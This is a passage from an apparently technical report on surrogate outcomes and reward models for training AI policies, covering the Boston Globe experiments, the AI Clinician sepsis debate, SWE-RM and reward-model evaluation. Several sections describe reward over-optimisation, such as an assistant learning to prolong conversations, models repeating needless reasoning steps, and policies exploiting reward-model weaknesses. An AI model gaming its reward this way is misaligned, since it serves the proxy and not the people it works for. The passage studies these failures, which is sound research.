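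Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, found a bias of this kind in data on Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Where hidden differences between people affected the results, the standard index missed the effects measured in an experiment. Their version came close by using indirect measurements of those differences. For example, test scores from before the training can stand in for ability. But their method can't recover an effect that bypasses the surrogates, because neither dataset contains both the action and the long-term outcome.

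### When only the sign has to be right

A policy that chooses between two actions needs to know which is better, but not by how much. Yang and colleagues therefore replace surrogacy and comparability with a weaker condition, *sign preservation*. For every pair of actions and every kind of customer, the index must give the effect the same sign as the true outcome does:

$$\text{sign}\left(\tilde\tau_{aa'}(x)\right) = \text{sign}\left(\tau_{aa'}(x)\right)$$

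If $a^*(X)$ is the best action for a customer and $\tilde a^*(X)$ is the action that the index favours, the average loss from using the index is

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\,\tau_{a^*\tilde a^*}(X)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{a^*(X) \ne \tilde a^*(X)\}\,\right]$$

The second factor is 1 when the two actions differ and 0 when they agree. An invented example shows how this works for a discount, with all effects in dollars of long-term revenue.

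| Subscribers | Share | True effect | Effect on the index | Loss per subscriber in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 30% | +60 | +25 | 0 |
| Long-standing | 50% | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| Occasional readers | 20% | −10 | +5 | 10 |

The index is off by 35 dollars for new subscribers, but this error loses no money because they still get the discount they should. For occasional readers, the index is off by 15 dollars, which is enough to make a losing discount look profitable, so they get a discount that loses 10 dollars per reader. The average loss across all subscribers is 2 dollars.

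The condition is easiest to meet when an action either works well or hardly works at all, because a small bias then rarely flips a sign. It is much harder to meet for an assistant that can write countless replies, because the index would have to rank every pair of replies correctly for every kind of customer.

It also assumes that the policy can treat each group separately. If the company in the example had to make the same offer to everyone, the discount would gain 6 dollars per subscriber, but the index would show a loss of 1.50 dollars, mainly because it underestimates the effect on new subscribers. Training an assistant changes one set of parameters used for all customers, so the sizes of the effects matter there too.

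### The surrogate paradox

In the *surrogate paradox*, an action moves the surrogate in one direction and the long-term outcome in the other, even though the two normally rise and fall together. Bibaut and colleagues describe how this could happen on a streaming service. Suppose half of the customers would renew anyway, and a redesign gets them to watch an extra hour a week. The other half, who are close to leaving, watch 0.2 hours less, and their renewal rate falls by three percentage points. Average viewing rises by 0.4 hours, so the straight-line model predicts that the overall renewal rate will rise by two points, but it falls by 1.5.

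A company can also cause the paradox itself. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from a workshop of industry experts. A team looks at past experiments and finds that changes which raised engagement at seven days also raised it at 60 days. It then tries to raise seven-day engagement by sending a notification every seven days. Users who open the app to check the notification will raise the seven-day measurement, but they have no new reason to use the app on day 60. If the notifications annoy them, some may leave sooner.

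Sigerson and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook sent only relevant notifications. Time spent on the service fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the control group. This suggests that annoyance affects long-run use. A policy trained on the early result would have learned to send more notifications. Training hard against a frozen reward model amounts to an automated search for shortcuts like this, which is one way over-optimisation begins.

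### The Boston Globe experiments

At *The Boston Globe*, Yang and colleagues used a surrogate index to maximise revenue over three years. Their surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over the first six months and the number of articles the subscriber read in each of the website's 20 most visited sections. Six months was long enough to see how subscribers behaved after an eight-week discount ended. The researchers used records from 2015 to 2018 to estimate how these surrogates were related to three-year revenue.

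The first experiment began in August 2018 with a sample of about 45,000 digital subscribers. A lottery gave 806 of them the discount, with better odds for those at higher risk of leaving. The researchers used the results to learn a policy that would give the discount to 21% of subscribers. It often chose subscribers at the highest risk of leaving, but it chose some at very low risk even more often. By the index's estimate, the policy would bring in $40 more per subscriber over three years than offering no discounts, with a 95% interval of $10 to $75.

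The second experiment, in July 2019, covered about 95,000 subscribers. The learned policy guided who received an offer, but the team kept some random assignment to keep learning. The 5,688 people selected received one of six offers at random: a thank-you email, a $20 gift card or one of four discounts. The policy learned from this experiment would send the thank-you email to about a quarter of subscribers, give about half one of the two smallest discounts, and send nearly all the rest nothing. Almost nobody would get the discount from the first experiment. The estimated gain was $30 per subscriber over three years, with an interval of $12 to $50.

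The estimated gain across the subscribers in both experiments is between $4 million and $5 million. These figures are projections from the index, not observed three-year revenue.

Yang and colleagues checked the method against real outcomes by repeating the analysis 18 months after the first experiment began, using 18-month revenue as the long-term outcome. Policies based on the index earned significantly more than offering no discounts when the index used two or more months of surrogates. They did not when it used only one month, which makes sense because the eight-week discount was still running then.

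Policies trained directly on short-term revenue, whether one month or six, did not detectably beat the status quo. A discount lowers revenue immediately and pays off only if the subscriber stays longer, so early revenue is a poor measure of the discount's value. Revenue became a useful surrogate once the model had learned how early revenue and reading together related to later revenue.

The policy based on six months of surrogates earned $8 less per subscriber than a policy learned from the true 18-month revenue, with a 95% interval from $24 less to $5 more. The two policies assigned the same action to 72% of subscribers.

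This is encouraging, but Yang and colleagues and Sigerson and colleagues both acknowledge that the test had little statistical power. The researchers evaluated the policies on a fifth of the data, which would contain only about 160 people who had received the discount. The whole difference also comes from the 28% of subscribers on whom the policies disagreed. An average loss of $8 across all subscribers is an average loss of about $29 within that group, with an interval from a loss of $86 to a gain of $18. The study therefore rules out very large losses but not losses that a newspaper would care about.

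The check was also easier than the real task. Six months of revenue was already known when the index made its prediction, and those months make up a third of the 18-month outcome but only a sixth of the three-year one. Comparability may also not last for three years. The researchers found some evidence that the relationships in their data had changed between the two experiments, which were less than a year apart.

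### What the platforms have found

Many online platforms run thousands of experiments a year, so their experience is better evidence of how often short-term results mislead. Sigerson and colleagues report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded at a day-long workshop. A typical problem for these platforms was to predict how a change to a ranking algorithm would affect daily users after six months, given seven days of data.

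Most participants thought that the short-run and long-run effects of a change seldom have opposite signs. Microsoft, for example, could not find an experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the other direction. But they also said that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies usually end ordinary experiments early when the effects are very large, good or bad, so the long-running ones are not a fair sample.

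The known reversals come mainly from changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive attempts to make money from game players, and some price changes. In the clearest case, a two-year holdout, Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its usual quality controls, including those against clickbait and pages built mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users.

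YouTube saw the reverse when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had risen above the comparison group's by three months. An assistant that writes its own replies constantly changes the quality of its content, so reversals are a bigger concern for the subscription company than for a company testing the colour of a button.

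Even when the sign stays the same, the size of an effect can change a lot. On Pinterest, a change to notification badges raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later. In an experiment that changed how many ads listeners heard on Pandora, a music service, some effects were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

The experts at the workshop advised starting with simple surrogates. They said it is often hard to beat an *autosurrogate*, which is an early measurement of the long-term outcome itself, such as the first two weeks of a two-month average. They were mostly judging whether it led to the same decisions as the long-term outcome would, which is easier than predicting the size of an effect. They also listed exceptions, such as rare events and choices that trade engagement against revenue. The *Globe*'s discounts look like one of these exceptions,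 since they sacrifice revenue now to keep subscribers later.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested autosurrogates on 200 experiments at Netflix, with 1,098 variants between them. For each user $i$ they predicted the average daily outcome over 63 days from the first 14 days:

$$\hat\mu_i = \hat\beta_0 + \sum_{t=1}^{14}\hat\beta_t Y_{it}$$

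The early and late results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. But most variants had no statistically significant effect, so a rule that always predicted "no effect" would also have matched the late results most of the time.

The launch decisions are more informative. For every 100 variants Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results, it would have launched 65 using the surrogate, along with about 17 others. None of the variants selected using the surrogate was significantly harmful at 63 days. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed successes. Running tests for two weeks instead of two months could allow up to four times as many experiments, so they judge that the faster method is probably better.

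These results support using early measurements for changes like those already tested. All 200 experiments concerned personalisation algorithms, and the first 14 days counted towards both the prediction and the outcome. Two months is also short compared with the year the subscription company cares about.

Models trained on ordinary records, without experiments, have a weaker track record. Pandora's experiment lasted 21 months, long enough to check several such methods against the true long-term effects. Sigerson and colleagues report that the methods often gave biased estimates, and that some got the sign of the effect wrong. The methods already controlled in detail for differences between users, so adding more user data may not solve the problem. The confidence intervals do little to reveal the bias, because they account for sampling error but not hidden causes.

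The experts concluded that a company needs at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate. Even a few can reveal that a surrogate is bad. But the results apply only to changes similar to those tested, so a surrogate that works for changes to ranking may fail for changes to notifications.

### Learning from past experiments

A company with many past experiments can use them to separate effects from correlations. Each experiment changed the surrogate, viewing, for reasons unrelated to customers' free time, so the company can check whether the experiments that raised viewing also raised renewal.

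A simple regression across experiments has the same problem when the effects are small. By chance, a test group may contain more people with free time than its control group, which raises both its viewing and its renewal. In the streaming example, an hour of viewing has no effect on renewal, but if the company ran many experiments that changed nothing, these chance differences alone would again make each hour appear to be worth five points.

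Bibaut and colleagues remove the bias by splitting each experiment into two halves at random. With one surrogate and $K$ experiments, their estimate of its effect is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\sum_{a=1}^{K}\bar S_{a,0}\,\bar Y_{a,1}}{\sum_{a=1}^{K}\bar S_{a,0}\,\bar S_{a,1}}$$

where $\bar S_{a,0}$ is the average change in the surrogate in one half of experiment $a$, and $\bar S_{a,1}$ and $\bar Y_{a,1}$ are the average changes in the surrogate and the outcome in the other half. Luck in one half is unrelated to luck in the other, so it averages out over many experiments.

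This method would correct the free-time example, but it might not prevent the surrogate paradox. It assumes that the surrogate has the same effect on people who differ in hidden ways, whereas an hour of viewing meant different things for customers who were likely to stay and for those close to leaving. Sigerson and colleagues say that the method also needs at least as many long experiments as the company's index has components, and that most companies have too few.

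A company can instead judge a surrogate by the decisions it would have led to. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to estimate the total long-term gain from launching products according to different measures. A new measure had a higher estimated gain than the existing one. By the time of the paper, Netflix had adopted the new measure and computed it for 257 tests. The subscription company could do something similar if it had randomly assigned customers to different versions of its assistant.

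### The AI Clinician

Researchers studying sepsis treatment mistook accurate predictions under the old policy for evidence about a new one. Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They must adjust the doses every few hours but may not learn for weeks whether the patient will survive.

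Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning on hospital records to look for better doses. Their AI Clinician sorted patients into 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. Using records of 79,073 admissions to other hospitals, they estimated its value at 84.5 and the doctors' at 56.9, on a scale from −100 to 100.

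Komorowski and colleagues also reported two simpler checks. They sorted the doctors' treatments by predicted return and showed that patients whose treatments had higher predicted returns were less likely to die, which they described as good calibration. In the second check, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given doses close to those the AI Clinician recommended.

Neither check shows that the recommendations would save lives. Suppose, for example, that doctors can see how ill a patient is but don't record it.

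| Patients | Share | Share given the drug | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 50% | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Mildly ill | 50% | 20% | 5% | 10% |

The drug helps both groups. But most patients who get it are severely ill, so 33% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated ones. A model that predicts these two rates is perfectly calibrated for the doctors' patients. A policy trained on it would never give the drug, and the model would predict that 18% of patients die. The actual death rate would be 30%, up from 25.5% under the doctors.

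Accurate predictions of long-run outcomes can mislead a policy trained on real medical records. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) describes a policy trained on sepsis data that tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients usually received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, so the algorithm favoured options that doctors had rarely tried. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, including Komorowski, co-wrote the paper.

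The same paper undermines the evidence from matching doses. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the recommended and actual doses, and for their learned policy, mortality was lowest where the gap was zero. They found the same pattern for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients get larger doses, and most of the recommended doses were small, so a large gap mainly meant that the patient was sicker.

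Importance sampling estimates the new policy's value by reweighting old records, but it can use few of them. If the policy recommends a single action at each decision, a patient's record counts only when the doctors' actions matched every recommendation. Even if they matched 70% of the time, only 1% of patients with 13 decisions would match throughout. In Gottesman and colleagues' test set of 3,855 patients, an average of only 25 counted. These patients were also unrepresentative, with stays averaging 3.7 four-hour periods instead of the usual 13.

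This selection can make terrible policies look good. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* gives the example of a policy that withholds treatment from critical patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the records of critical patients who died would drop out of the estimate, making the policy's value misleadingly high.

In most of the 500 models that Komorowski and colleagues built, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' own treatment, a warning sign that Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Jeter and colleagues also built their own version of the system, which recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

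In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that the estimate for giving no drugs used only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician did not share this bias because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used different data, a different model and a single hand-picked patient.

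The objections to the re-creation are fair, and it reveals little about the original system. The defence of the value estimate is less convincing. Recommending more of one drug does not show that the patients whose treatment happened to match the recommendations were typical. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model predicted 22.47% mortality under the doctors' policy, when the actual figure was 22.5%. But the model in the invented example would predict overall mortality under the doctors exactly, and the policy trained on it would still kill patients.

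Researchers can run a new policy in a simulator and see what happens, which they cannot do with hospital records. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes such a test on a simplified sepsis model by Oberst and Sontag, in which the learning algorithm was not given everything that affected the patients. Both importance sampling and a learned model of the disease overestimated how well the new policy would perform, and it performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

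Komorowski and colleagues called for clinical trials of the AI Clinician from the start and never presented it as ready for patients. They also limited it to actions that doctors took fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, its recommendation matched what more than 5% of doctors had done. Gottesman and colleagues recommend this kind of restriction and advise researchers to check how many patients' records support an estimate.

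Some researchers have nevertheless continued to judge a new policy by the old one's results. *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* linked predicted returns to mortality under the doctors' policy, then used that link to estimate mortality under the AI's policy.

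## Which test results foretell whether training against the model will work?

Which test results are informative depends on how training turns predictions into rewards, because an error that ruins training with one method may have no effect with another. Suppose a coding agent makes four attempts at one task. The table gives each attempt's true chance of success and its scores from three invented reward models.

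| | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of success | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Low model | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Swapped model | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Scrambled model | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In *best-of-n* selection, the developer uses only the highest-scoring attempt, so only the top of the ranking matters. The low and scrambled models both pick attempt 1. The swapped model picks attempt 2, which is less likely to succeed.

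Algorithms such as GRPO use all four scores. They compare each attempt with the others at the same task and convert its score $r_i$ into an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The true chances give advantages of 1.3, 0.6, −0.6 and −1.3. The low model gives the same advantages, because subtracting the average removes any error that all four attempts share. The swapped model gives every advantage the right sign. The scrambled model, which was perfect for best-of-n, gives the second-best attempt −1.3 and the worst +0.6.

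Dividing by the standard deviation also removes errors of scale, but it magnifies noise. If four attempts are equally good and their scores differ by 0.01 by chance, training treats those differences as large.

A fixed threshold works only if the scores are accurate. If the developer keeps every attempt that scores at least 0.6, the low model wrongly rejects attempt 2. If the developer instead adds the score to another reward, such as a 1 for passing the tests, an error shared by all attempts at a task still cancels, but the spread of the scores determines how much they count relative to the tests.

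Best-of-n becomes more demanding as $n$ grows, because a single overrated failure can be selected. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained a reward model with and without a penalty on extreme scores. The two versions improved by similar amounts on a standard benchmark, 7.7 points with the penalty and 6.4 without it. When they were used to pick among solutions to school mathematics problems, accuracy with the penalized version rose with $n$ and then levelled off, while accuracy with the other version peaked early and eventually fell below random choice.

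### Adding up predictions rewards delay

A long-horizon reward model can also score every step of an episode, but adding up those scores is a mistake because each one already covers everything that follows. In the earlier three-step example, the predictions of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.9, which counts the same future success three times. An agent that made no progress and stayed at 0.5 for five steps would receive 2.5, more than the agent that made steady progress. Trained on this sum, the subscription company's assistant would learn to prolong conversations with contented customers.

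TRACE avoids this by rewarding the changes in the prediction. In this example, the changes of 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.3 no matter how many pointless steps the agent adds.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that language models trained on summed scores for their reasoning steps learned to repeat unnecessary steps. One of its remedies caps the scores so that most steps earn zero and poor ones earn a negative score, which requires a well-chosen threshold. Another subtracts neighbouring scores, so that the return from any step depends only on that step's score and whether the final answer is correct. A survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), describes a third remedy, which replaces the sum of future rewards with their minimum, so that extra steps can lower the return but not raise it.

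### Potential-based shaping

Rewarding changes in value is closely related to *potential-based shaping*. The *potential* $\Phi(s)$ can be any function of the situation, including a value prediction. At each step, shaping adds the following to the ordinary reward:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this addition never changes which policy is best. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) contrasts it with ad hoc bonuses, which lack this guarantee. Even a bonus that the agent can earn only once may change which trajectories it prefers.

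The proof works because almost everything cancels. Over an episode of $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero after the episode ends, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the policy can't affect the starting state. In the three-step example without discounting, the shaping rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and −0.8. A success adds 1, for a total of 0.5, and a failure adds nothing, for a total of −0.5. The difference is still exactly 1, and it would be 1 however wrong the predictions were, so bad predictions can slow training but can't change its goal.

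That protection requires the true outcome to be part of the reward. The subscription company has no outcome during training, so it would have to leave out the final −0.8 and reward the assistant with 0.3, the difference between the first prediction and the last. Training would then push the assistant to raise the last prediction, whether or not that prediction was right.

*Length Value Model* (2026), which proposes using predictions of a response's remaining length as the potential, notes two more conditions. The potential must stay fixed while the policy trains, and shaping must use the same discount factor as the return. Suppose the company sets $\gamma$ to 0.95 but rewards undiscounted changes in the prediction. An assistant that raises the prediction by 0.3 now and lets it fall back to its starting value ten replies later would still gain $0.3 - 0.95^{10}\times 0.3 = 0.12$ in discounted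 reward.

*Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) mentions work in which shaping with another policy's values did harm. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about which policy is best, not whether training will find it.

### SWE-RM and the two verifiers

Coding agents are useful for studying which of a reward model's test results predict whether training will work, because developers can train an agent against the reward model and then run software tests to see whether the agent improved. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) did this with a reward model that reads a finished attempt at a programming task and predicts whether the software tests will pass.

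They had three language models attempt tasks from open-source software projects and collected more than 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable. Running the tests gave each trajectory its label. A language model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time, then learned to read the whole trajectory and the final code change and answer "yes" or "no". If $l_y$ and $l_n$ are the log-probabilities of the two answers, the score is

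$$r = \frac{e^{l_y}}{e^{l_y}+e^{l_n}}$$

The reward model is trained with cross-entropy on the final outcome and makes one prediction per trajectory. Because it reads the whole trajectory, a version limited to about 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of them, so the final model accepts up to 256,000 tokens.

The main test set was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 tasks from real projects. Picking the highest-scoring of 32 attempts raised the success rate of the agent Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%.

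Some choices in building the model affected calibration a lot but selection very little. Expected calibration error on Flash's attempts was 0.080 when the training data had two successes for every failure, and 0.349 when it had one success for every eight failures. Between the same two models, AUC, the chance that a success outscores a failure, fell only from 0.805 to 0.778, and the success rate after selection fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%. A model trained mostly on failures tends to predict failure too often, but it does so for good and bad attempts alike, so their ranking changes little.

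Shum and colleagues began this work after two early models, which they call verifiers A and B, gave unexpectedly different results as rewards for training. The agent trained on A improved smoothly, while training on B became unstable and collapsed. A developer would have considered the two equally good based on selection, which raised the success rate by 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. But A did better on other tests, with an AUC 0.095 higher than B's and a calibration error about a third as large.

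In the main training runs, the agent made 16 attempts at each task, and the algorithm standardised their rewards within the group, as in the formula for $A_i$. The combined reward was the SWE-RM score plus 1 if the attempt passed the tests, or minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on this combination solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained on test results alone. The table gives success rates on four other benchmarks.

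| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated model only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The second row is the most relevant to a company that can't observe outcomes during training. An agent trained only on predictions did about as well as one trained on the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, it learned faster at first but made less progress later, which Shum and colleagues attribute to inaccurate scores.

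The reward model in the last row did badly even though its selection results were comparable. It is a third model, not verifier B, and was trained on only 5,000 trajectories.

### Was it calibration or ranking?

Shum and colleagues conclude that both AUC and calibration matter for training. Their experiments can't separate the effects of the two, because the bad models were worse on both. The models also differed in their training data. Verifier A was trained on data from several agents and several collections of tasks, with two successes per failure. Verifier B was trained on data from one collection and from a different agent than those it would score, with four failures per success. Any of these differences could have made B's scores unreliable on new behaviour.

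Their theoretical argument for calibration also requires more than calibration. They argue that a calibrated reward model gives the same expected training update as the true outcomes would. But a model that gives every attempt the average success rate is calibrated, and it produces no useful update. For the argument to hold, the score would have to be right for each kind of attempt, not just on average among attempts with the same score.

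Standardising rewards within a task further weakens the case for testing calibration, because it removes any error shared by all attempts at that task before it reaches the policy. Some calibration errors survive. If a model scores all the good attempts close to 1 and spreads out the scores of the bad ones, training will put too much effort into telling bad attempts apart. The reported AUC pools 16,000 trajectories from all 500 tasks, so a model can raise it just by recognising easy tasks.

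To help test whether poor calibration was the main reason training collapsed, a developer could pass verifier B's scores through a strictly increasing correction curve and repeat the training. The curve would improve calibration without changing AUC or selection, so if training still collapsed, calibration would not have been the main problem. Until someone runs this experiment, poor ranking within tasks seems the more likely cause.

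### Contextual Early Reward

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a reward doesn't need calibrated scores. Its method, Contextual Early Reward, scores a coding agent's attempt before the agent has finished. For each training task, a strong language model compares earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed and writes a weighted checklist. An item might be whether the agent found the relevant code or checked its change for side effects. A cheaper model scores the first 40 steps of each new attempt against the checklist. The advantage is the score minus the group's average, not divided by the standard deviation.

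The scores are not probabilities, and Yao and colleagues show that they needn't be. If $V(h)$ is the true value of an unfinished attempt $h$, it is enough that

$$s(h) = V(h) + b$$

where the error $b$ can differ from task to task but is the same for all attempts at one task. Best-of-n needs even less, because any score that puts the attempts in the right order leads to the same choice.

Order alone is not quite enough for training. Let $g_i$ be the change to the policy's parameters that would make attempt $i$ more likely. Leaving aside details of the algorithm, the update is proportional to

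$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i - r_j)(g_i - g_j)$$

If the model gets the size of a gap wrong, that pair has too much or too little influence, and if it gets the order wrong, the pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Yao and colleagues show that random errors of both kinds partly average out over a batch. Their batches contained 16 groups of attempts, which would cut the random part of the error to a quarter, but averaging doesn't reduce an error that always favours the same behaviour.

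The checklist scores correctly ordered 60.9% of 21,938 pairs of attempts in which one attempt had a better test result than the other, which is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The average moved between 53.9% and 70.1% over training. If all the gaps between attempts were equally large and the mistakes fell at random, being right 61% of the time and wrong 39% of the time would still give a net push in the right direction, 22% as strong as if every pair were ordered correctly.

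The agent trained with Contextual Early Reward solved 51.6% of held-out tasks on average over three splits of SWE-bench Verified, up from 44.5% before training. An agent trained on complete attempts and real test results solved 49.7%. The reported uncertainty of about one point either way doesn't include variation between training runs, so the two methods are best regarded as equal. Contextual Early Reward used 52.7% fewer tokens during training and could learn from more groups of attempts. In 34.3% of groups, every attempt had the same test result, so an agent could learn nothing from the tests. The checklist method discarded only 9.9% of groups, either because the judging model found no real difference between attempts or because the scores were too close together to trust.

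So a reward that ranks only three in five pairs of attempts correctly can train a good agent, provided that its mistakes don't all favor the same trait. Pairwise agreement doesn't measure whether they do. A developer could check by looking at the misordered pairs for something the wrongly preferred attempts have in common, such as length or a confident tone.

The study's checklists also drew on test results from earlier attempts at the same tasks. The subscription company would have no equivalent, because it never sees the same customer's year twice. Agreement was also higher on old attempts than during training, so a test on old data would have overestimated agreement during training. It reached 72.9% on held-out pairs from the historical data, though those pairs came from the same trajectories that the researchers had used to tune the weights.

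Selection results can be optimistic in the same way. When Yao and colleagues used SWE-RM to choose among eight attempts by each of two newer agents, it beat random choice by only about three points. They attribute the small gain to differences between these agents and the ones SWE-RM was trained on, although choosing from eight attempts also leaves less room for improvement than choosing from 32.

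### Accuracy and policy regret

SWE-RM involved only a few reward models. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared ten, which they trained on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels each time. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair they measured the proxy's accuracy, meaning how often it agreed with the true reward about which of two responses was better. They then measured how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

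$$\frac{J(\pi_{\text{proxy}}) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi_{\text{true}}) - J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, and the other two policies come from optimising the proxy and the true reward in the same way. A result of 1 means the proxy worked as well as the true reward. The shortfall is the *policy regret*.

Accuracy was a useful but unreliable guide to the policy's result, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO training. Proxies with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different policies.

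If a proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, an accuracy of 75% means that half of any gain in the proxy's score is a gain in true reward. Wen and colleagues found proxies that departed from this relationship, probably because errors in practice are often tied to particular kinds of response and so are not independent noise.

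It also matters which responses the reward model misjudges. The most informative test pairs for best-of-n compare middling responses with poor ones, while those for PPO, which changed the policy more, compare very good responses with middling ones. A trained policy soon stops producing poor responses, so recognising them becomes less useful. Many test sets for reward models contain easy comparisons, and a high score on those is a poor predictor of how later training will go.

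According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), benchmark accuracy may mislead when the policy's own outputs look different from the benchmark's. Testing on responses from the policy that will be trained is meant to address this, but it didn't consistently help in Wen and colleagues' experiments. For PPO, the correlation was 0.65 with the policy's own responses and 0.61 with the original mixture, while for best-of-n it was 0.64 and 0.75. The starting policy's responses may also be a poor sample of what it will write after training.

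Scoring five responses per prompt instead of two slightly raised the correlation for PPO, from 0.64 to 0.67. Keeping the policy closer to its starting point seemed to help more. In a separate set of runs, a moderate penalty on KL divergence raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.67. That comparison is noisy, since the same setting without a penalty had earlier given 0.61.

In Wen and colleagues' study, expected calibration error barely correlated with the results (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO). SWE-RM measured a different kind of calibration, so the two studies' findings don't directly contradict each other. Wen and colleagues checked whether the gap between two scores matched the chance of ordering the pair correctly under the Bradley–Terry model, not whether any score matched the frequency of a real outcome. Their result is a reason to ignore calibration when choosing a preference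 model, but it doesn't show whether calibration matters for a model that predicts renewals.

### A test with human votes

Wen and colleagues' main experiments used another reward model as the ground truth. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judgments instead. They used each of nine reward models to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers, then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers.

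Training with the best of the nine reward models raised the chatbot's rating from 1178 to 1216. Four of the others produced chatbots rated between 1172 and 1176, no better than before training. One of these four reward models had 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model did not guarantee improvement.

Plain accuracy on pairs of answers, judged against human preferences, best predicted the final ratings. AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones also did well, better than most measures based on correctness. But when Frick and colleagues had the reward models rank 20 existing chatbots, the Spearman or Kendall correlation with the human ranking had almost no relation to later success. Training depends instead on telling apart two answers from the same chatbot.

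A reward model's accuracy in its weakest categories predicted the final ratings better than its average accuracy did. The categories included mathematics, coding and easy prompts, and accuracy near the bottom of the range had a correlation of 0.80 with the ratings. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one area. The subscription company could therefore report accuracy separately for billing problems, faults and cancellations.

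With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 has an approximate 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.96. The researchers also compared many measures, so the highest correlation is probably partly due to luck. They trained with *direct preference optimisation*, using the reward model only to choose a better and a worse response from 16 candidates. Training didn't use the size of the scores, so we can't tell from this study whether calibration matters.

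Robotics offers some support for checking the size of errors too. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that reward models with a lower average error on held-out trajectories led to clearly better policies in simulated tasks. Those models scored a robot's progress, so they resemble a long-horizon reward model more than a human preference model does.

### Errors that do no harm

One reason accuracy predicts so imperfectly is that it counts every mistake equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which mistakes actually affect training. In the simplest version of their model, the speed at which training promotes a response $y$ is

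$$\pi(y)\left(r(y) - \bar r\right)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the policy's current probability of giving that response and $\bar r$ is its average reward. If a bad response already scores below the average, training suppresses it whether its exact score is right or wrong. A mistake about a very rare response also has little effect at first, because the policy hardly ever produces it. That protection is temporary. The longer the training, the rarer the response has to be for the guarantee to hold.

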